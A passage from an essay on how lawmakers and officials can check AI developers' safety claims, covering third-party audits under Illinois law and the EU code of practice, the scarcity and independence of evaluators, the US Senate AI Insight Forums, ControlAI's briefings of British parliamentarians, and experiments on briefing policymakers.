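An official could easily misread a clean report. The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and judges whether it has substantially complied with the law, including by following its own published safety framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it. State officials receive a redacted copy of the report, and the developer publishes the summary of the findings. An official who finds the report too technical may rely on that summary, and would then be deferring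 to the company's account of its own audit. The law does, however, prohibit materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework.

Some powerful models may escape the audit because the threshold counts the computing used to train a model, including later adjustments, but not the computing used to run it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that the computing used to run models has become more important to their performance, and warns against tying rules to one particular use of computing power.

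Latham & Watkins also expects a shortage of auditors. Accounting firms may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or have ties to the companies.

### External evaluators under the EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to a test of the models themselves. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers can voluntarily use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that there had been talk of dropping independent external evaluation, but the final version kept it as an obligation for companies that sign.

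The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the terms. Evaluators must have relevant expertise and follow strict security and confidentiality rules. In return, developers must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator with such access could properly test a claim about pathogens.

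A developer can skip external evaluation if it has shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exception could apply often while evaluators are scarce, and a developer that dislikes scrutiny has little reason to search hard. An official without any technical knowledge can check how hard the company searched by asking whom it approached, when, and on what terms. Companies can also decline to sign the code. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by the start of 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues.

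### Private evaluators

Several non-profit organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, already test models for developers. Brundage and colleagues estimated at the end of 2025 that the whole field, including government institutes, employed only a few hundred people full-time. Most evaluators could only send a model questions and study the answers. Those who got early access rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days. They almost never saw training data or the model's internal workings, and a developer could change the model during a test without telling them.

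Developers also influence the timing and scope of tests and what evaluators may publish. Philanthropists provide some of the money, so evaluators depend less on fees. But even evaluators that take no money from a company depend on its goodwill for access, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. Gujarat's plants lacked this power over their auditors, because a plant that submitted no audit risked closure.

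METR has reviewed an unredacted safety document and then said publicly whether the company's redactions were reasonable. Illinois could ask its auditors to do the same, so officials would not have to take a developer's word for what it had redacted.

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most audits under public supervision, partly because governments struggle to recruit enough experts. Several contributors to their paper work for organisations that could gain business if audits became compulsory, but they also know this small field better than almost anyone. Their account of the field's weaknesses therefore deserves more trust than their preference for private auditors.

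### Applying the Gujarat reform to AI

A central fund would be the easiest part to copy. Brundage and colleagues suggest a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator, or payment by insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk. They do not recommend any of these over the others because there is little evidence on how they perform. The case for separating auditors from the companies' money is particularly strong in AI because there are so few large developers, and an auditor with three equal clients would lose a third of its income if it offended one of them.

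Random assignment should be limited to evaluators with the right skills, since Apollo Research specialises in deception by AI models and SecureBio in biological risks. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client takes a long time, as it surely would at an AI company.

Backchecks would be the hardest part. A college could measure the same chimney with the same equipment ten days after the auditor, but two AI evaluators may get different results because the developer has updated the model or they asked their questions slightly differently. A discrepancy would therefore not show that either had been dishonest. Developers could help by keeping an unchanged copy of each model for a second evaluator to test. Accuracy bonuses might also backfire, because evaluators who earned more for agreeing with each other might all run the same standard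 tests and ignore an unusual danger.

### Deferring to the assessor instead

One could object that an official who accepts an auditor's finding without testing it is still deferring, as she would be with her own adviser. If the developer pays the auditor, she may in effect be deferring to the developer.

The objection is right about the auditors in Gujarat's old system, whose reports mostly said what the plants wanted. It could be right about AI auditors too. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and consider the top two unachievable for now. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and they can rule out serious deception only at the highest. An auditor's report at a low level may therefore repeat the developer's own statements.

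It is often easier to check an assessor than a developer. An official who knows nothing about machine learning can ask who hired the assessor, what it requested but did not receive, whether it has ever failed a client, and whether a second assessor agreed. Nobody will think less of her for asking, because these are ordinary questions about money and procedure. She is no longer deferring if the answers would change her decision. Similarly, anyone could have plotted the Gujarat readings and seen how many fell just below the limit without knowing any chemistry.

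But she may not want to ask. An official who approves a model after a clean audit can blame the auditor if the model causes harm, while one who overrules the auditor must defend her decision alone. Leaver's regulators, who were lenient to avoid criticism, would probably welcome a clean audit. Financial auditors have long complained that the public expects an audit to guarantee that there is no fraud, when auditors promise much less. Officials could easily make the same mistake about AI audits, especially if they want protection from blame.

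Even an accurate report achieves little if nobody acts on it. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of even the smallest company it requires to be audited.

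## Structured briefings

Officials usually learn about audits and developers' claims in spoken briefings. An official who doesn't follow the explanation and hides her confusion gains little from an audit, even if the auditor is honest. A structured briefing has a format, speakers and rules for questions that are chosen in advance so that officials can understand and challenge what they hear.

### What would make asking easier

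Officials should be able to ask questions anonymously, which would remove the signalling motive that Chandrasekhar and colleagues found in the Karnataka villages. The chair can collect questions on cards or by phone and read them out. This works badly in a meeting of three people, because everyone can guess who asked. A private meeting gives weaker protection, since it hides the question from colleagues but not from the briefer. If the briefer works for a developer, the company learns which claims the official cannot test.

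Speakers should explain the basics before anyone has to ask. If the first slide defines "parameter", nobody has to admit not knowing the word. But anyone still confused afterwards will stand out, so it is even more important to allow anonymous questions, and officials may need a second session they can attend without giving a reason.

The organisers should invite experts who disagree. One of them can then ask the awkward question that an official would not, and the officials' silence no longer looks like general agreement with the company's engineer.

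Officials also need a written list of the points that experts dispute. Without one, a confused official cannot tell whether she has missed something basic or whether nobody knows the answer. The list should identify who holds each view and who pays them. Otherwise, a company could make a settled question look open by finding one dissenter.

The usual formats each do some of this.

| | Public hearing | Closed forum | Small private meeting |
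|---|---|---|---|
| Can an official ask without colleagues hearing? | No | Only in writing | Yes |
| Can she ask without the briefer knowing who asked? | No | Only in writing | No |
| Do speakers explain the basics unasked? | If the witnesses choose to | If the organisers require it | Easily, at her pace |
| Does she hear opposing experts? | If the committee invites them | If the organisers invite them | Seldom in the same meeting |
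| Can outsiders check what the speakers said? | Yes | Only from statements and leaks | No |

Officials can ask questions more easily when a briefing is private, but outsiders are then less able to correct a false answer. Organisers could publish the speakers' slides and answers without naming the people who asked the questions.

### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

The US Senate tried the closed format in 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, hosted nine AI Insight Forums with three colleagues between September and December. The senators heard from 165 guests, according to *2023’s most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023).

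The first forum had 22 guests, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reports that more than 65 senators came, about 60% of the guests were from well-known technology companies, and the organisers allowed no questions. Schumer had said he wanted experts to talk to one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen" (VentureBeat, *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed door*).

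Senators from both parties objected. Josh Hawley wanted the executives to testify in open hearings, and Elizabeth Warren complained that senators had to sit and "ask no questions", according to Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023). Wyoming Public Media (2023) reported that Maria Cantwell did not understand why the meeting was closed to the public but still found it helpful. Cynthia Lummis had expected "a nothingburger" but said she learned a lot.

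A ban on questions removes the embarrassment of asking them, and it means nobody can take a colleague's silence as a sign of understanding. But it also stops senators from testing what they hear or clearing up their confusion. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* made a similar criticism, arguing that executives' prepared remarks were of limited use if the aim was to let lawmakers ask questions "without the fear of looking uninformed". Schumer could have met that aim, and still kept senators from making speeches, by reading out their written questions without names.

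Later forums were smaller, and senators did ask questions. Mike Capps, the head of an AI company who spoke at the seventh, told Lazzaro that the questions were strong and the senators well informed. He thought meeting behind closed doors had helped, because nobody was trying to produce a moment for television. The signalling account predicts this when the audience shrinks. But Capps also said that the senators who came were the ones really trying to learn. By Miller's count, only two senators besides the four hosts attended any of the eighth forum. Senators ashamed of knowing little may have stayed away, along with those who were busy or uninterested.

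The eighth forum came closest to showing senators where experts disagree. Schumer gave each of the 17 guests up to thirty seconds to state the probability that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks, would end in disaster. Some said zero. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has long warned of the danger, noticed that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. A senator could have spotted that pattern without any technical knowledge. But the probabilities alone didn't explain why the experts disagreed, and thirty seconds left little time for reasons. Time was short at other forums too. One gave sixteen guests two hours, which averages seven and a half minutes each if no senator spoke.

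The balance of speakers also varied. The ninth forum, on national security, had 21 guests, only three of whom came from civil society groups or a trade union. Miller reports that the guests spent little time on whether the government should buy more military AI at all. A listener who knew nothing about the subject could easily have taken that as agreement.

### A House roundtable in April 2026

On 16 April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a less formal roundtable with AI executives, academics and policy specialists. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on Representative Dave Min's website, describes members taking turns voicing their fears. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel thought "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, did not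 think AI would kill them but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

Crane put his very basic question to a panel of specialists while a reporter listened. Others seemed more impressed than afraid. Eric Burlison compared one company's automated factories to Star Trek and asked what congressional districts could do to attract AI firms. Maxwell Frost, the youngest member of Congress, said he had no faith in Congress to set sensible limits.

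None of the reported remarks suggests that members were hiding fear or ignorance about where AI is heading. Confusion over a technical explanation would be harder to detect, because a member can ask whether AI will destroy humanity without revealing whether she understood the previous answer. Journalists are also unlikely to report that somebody asked what a model is.

### ControlAI's private briefings

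The fullest account of private briefings comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 members of Britain's parliaments and assemblies between late 2024 and May 2025. She estimates in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots. The lawmakers and their staff welcomed the chance to ask basic, even "silly", questions. One in three lawmakers agreed to support the campaign publicly.

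*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, a later post by García Martínez, covers 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026, 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with staff alone. By then the campaign had over 100 supporters, who had backed a statement that cites experts' warnings of extinction, describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

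The remark about silly questions is some of the best evidence that politicians hold back questions about AI elsewhere. If they could ask them comfortably in committee, they would have less reason to be grateful for a private meeting. García Martínez also found that staff were candid about what they did and did not understand. She gives this as a reason to test new arguments on staff first, which may mean that the politicians they worked for were less open even in private. But she did not count questions or compare these meetings with public ones. She considers lack of time and staff the main limit on what parliamentarians know, so they may have been grateful for 45 minutes of explanation because they were busy rather than embarrassed.

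Her figures are weak evidence that briefings work because she was asking for support, met only people who agreed to see her, and had no comparison group. She does not report testing anyone's knowledge before or after. She puts little trust in praise, since parliamentarians are usually too polite to call a meeting a waste of time. She looks instead for actions such as joining the campaign, but parliamentarians can agree with a campaign without understanding the issue.

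In a later assessment, lgonza and a co-author report that the campaign had 125 supporters by May 2026, and that about 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support it signed after a meeting. Both disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. They compare ControlAI's recruitment with that of eight other British campaigns but not with similar parliamentarians who received no briefing, and they accept that some signatories might have reached the same view anyway.

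### Understanding or a different authority

García Martínez, describing how she persuades people, writes that if an advocate says AI could cause human extinction, the listener will probably ask "How so?", and the advocate then has to prove it. She recommends opening instead with the 2023 statement in which Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads called this risk a global priority, and handing over the list of names. One parliamentarian noticed that even Bill Gates had signed.

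A briefing should encourage officials to ask "How so?" An official who drops the question because of the names is deferring to the signatories rather than to a lobbyist. Some signatories, including Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, run AI developers. A parliamentarian might therefore defer to developers and end up supporting stricter regulation of them.

The names may also serve only to get the argument heard. García Martínez then explains how companies train AI models and why their engineers cannot fully predict them, and she wants parliamentarians to be able to make the case in their own words. Some of them resisted and tested what they heard. A few suspected that chief executives exaggerate the danger to attract investors, and one said that a company's board would stop anything too risky.

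Recruitment became easier after the first 40 to 50 signatures, partly because parliamentarians saw colleagues they trusted taking part. The later signatures are therefore harder to interpret. Each new supporter could cite dozens of earlier signatories, who may have understood the argument themselves or relied on somebody else.

ControlAI's meetings offer privacy and plain explanations but usually only one side of the argument. Parliamentarians do hear the other side, since several told García Martínez that technology companies often lobby them. But when the two sides come on different days, neither has to answer the other, and an official who cannot judge between them may follow the one they heard last. A joint session would test the arguments better. ControlAI could also show the statement to half its audience with the names and to the other half without them. A reasonable person might give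 expert opinion some weight, so support might fall somewhat without the names, but a collapse would mean the explanation had persuaded very few people.

### Experiments on training and briefing officials

Unlike García Martínez's accounts, randomised experiments can show whether teaching or briefing changes what officials do. In the most intensive one, *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) studied about 200 officials in Pakistan who had just entered the senior civil service by competitive examination. (The researchers call them deputy ministers.) Each official chose between a book on how to tell cause from correlation and a self-help book, and a lottery weighted towards that choice decided which one they got. Both groups then wrote two essays of about 1,500 words, watched a lecture by their book's author and discussed it.

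About six months later, officials trained in causal evidence scored 0.8 standard deviations higher than the others in the training academy's assessment of research methods, and 0.5 higher in public policy. They were willing to spend more on randomised trials and less on data that showed only a correlation. The amount they would pay for a senior bureaucrat's advice did not change.

The researchers also asked the officials to choose between treating schoolchildren for intestinal worms and building school computer labs. They recommended the labs to everyone, "given IT is the future". Then they showed the officials a short summary of a randomised trial in which deworming raised hourly earnings by 13% up to 20 years later. The share of trained officials who chose deworming rose from 40% to 80%, while the comparison group hardly reacted. The increase came from trained officials who had expected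 a smaller benefit.

The trained officials seemed less deferential when they rejected a recommendation that people involved in their training had made without evidence. But they accepted a few lines about a trial they had not examined. They may have learned to test claims, or they may have learned which kind of claim to trust. If they learned the second, a developer would only have to present its results in the form they trust to persuade them.

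Adam Zelizer's experiments tested something closer to an ordinary briefing. In the Niskanen Center podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), he describes working in 2015 as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs in a southern US state. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and gave each of about 75 legislators four of them, chosen at random, with a page of research and about 15 minutes of discussion. For every 20 legislators he briefed, roughly one more became a cosponsor.

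Zelizer repeated the study in 2016 and also looked at legislators who shared an office with someone he had briefed. Pooling both years, he estimates that the effect on office mates was about 60% as large as the effect on the legislators briefed. The 2016 results are less certain than this estimate suggests. *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (Zelizer 2018) reports that briefings by staff raised cosponsorship by 16.7 percentage points before adjustment. After adjustment for differences between bills and legislators, the increase was 4.4 points with a standard error of 3.7, which is compatible with no effect. Briefings by an advocate had almost no effect before or after adjustment (1.4 and 0.7 points).

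*Limits of Lobbying*, which covers four experiments in two states between 2016 and 2018, also found that a nonpartisan staff member influenced legislators more than a keen advocate or professional lobbyists did. This supports having neutral staff run briefings, although the staff member may have had more influence because legislators trusted her more, not because they understood her better.

The office mates' behaviour is closer to deference, as they seem to have taken their position from a colleague. Christian Fong, who studies how members of Congress follow better-informed colleagues, says on the same podcast that members are evasive about how they decide and like to give "the impression of being really in control, of knowing a lot of things". He describes this concealment as an aside, not as a research finding. His remarks also suggest that a confused legislator can copy a friend on the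 right committee instead of relying on the company's lobbyist.

The experiment that dealt with AI measured only whether legislators paid attention to the material, not whether they understood it. Schiff and Schiff sent American state legislators messages from a civil society organisation and recorded whether they opened a fact sheet or story, or signed up for or attended a webinar. According to their account, as reposted by The Living Library, stories such as one about a man wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition error raised engagement by 30% over basic information about the organisation. Expert information raised it about as much. Technical material therefore did not seem to deter legislators when they could open it alone at a desk, where nobody would see whether they understood it.

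### A trial that would measure embarrassment and deference

None of these experiments was designed to measure embarrassment. The ones involving the computer-lab recommendation and the office mates come closest to measuring deference, but the researchers did not record in either case whether anyone checked a claim before accepting it.

A better trial could use legislative staff or new civil servants at a training academy where attendance is compulsory, so that embarrassed people could not stay away. Before the briefing, researchers would test each participant's knowledge of AI and ask how competent they felt. Everyone would then hear a fictional developer make ten claims about a fictional model, five true and five false, with the same amount of time and access to the same independent expert. The researchers would explain the deception afterwards.

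All participants would type their questions, and a chairman would show the questions on a screen. In half the sessions, chosen at random, each question would appear with the asker's name. Because everyone would type, the two groups of sessions would differ only in whether the askers were named.

At the end, each participant would confidentially mark the terms she had not understood. The researchers would measure concealment by counting how many of those terms she never asked about. To measure deference, they would record which claims she accepted without consulting the expert or asking for evidence, and how often she accepted true and false claims. A participant who accepts 80% of the true claims and 75% of the false ones is hardly testing what she is told.

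The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose 40% of participants check a typical false claim when their names are visible and 55% do so when they are anonymous. With one such claim per person, researchers would need about 170 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more because people in the same room influence one another. With ten people per session and a modest correlation of 0.05 between their responses, the number is multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45, which gives about 250 people in each group. The trial would then take 50 sessions, more than one year's intake at the Pakistani academy could fill.

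The embarrassment hypothesis predicts that anonymity will help most among participants who feel incompetent, including those who scored well on the test. If anonymous participants asked more questions but accepted just as many false claims, that would mean participants do hide what they don't understand, but defer for some other reason.
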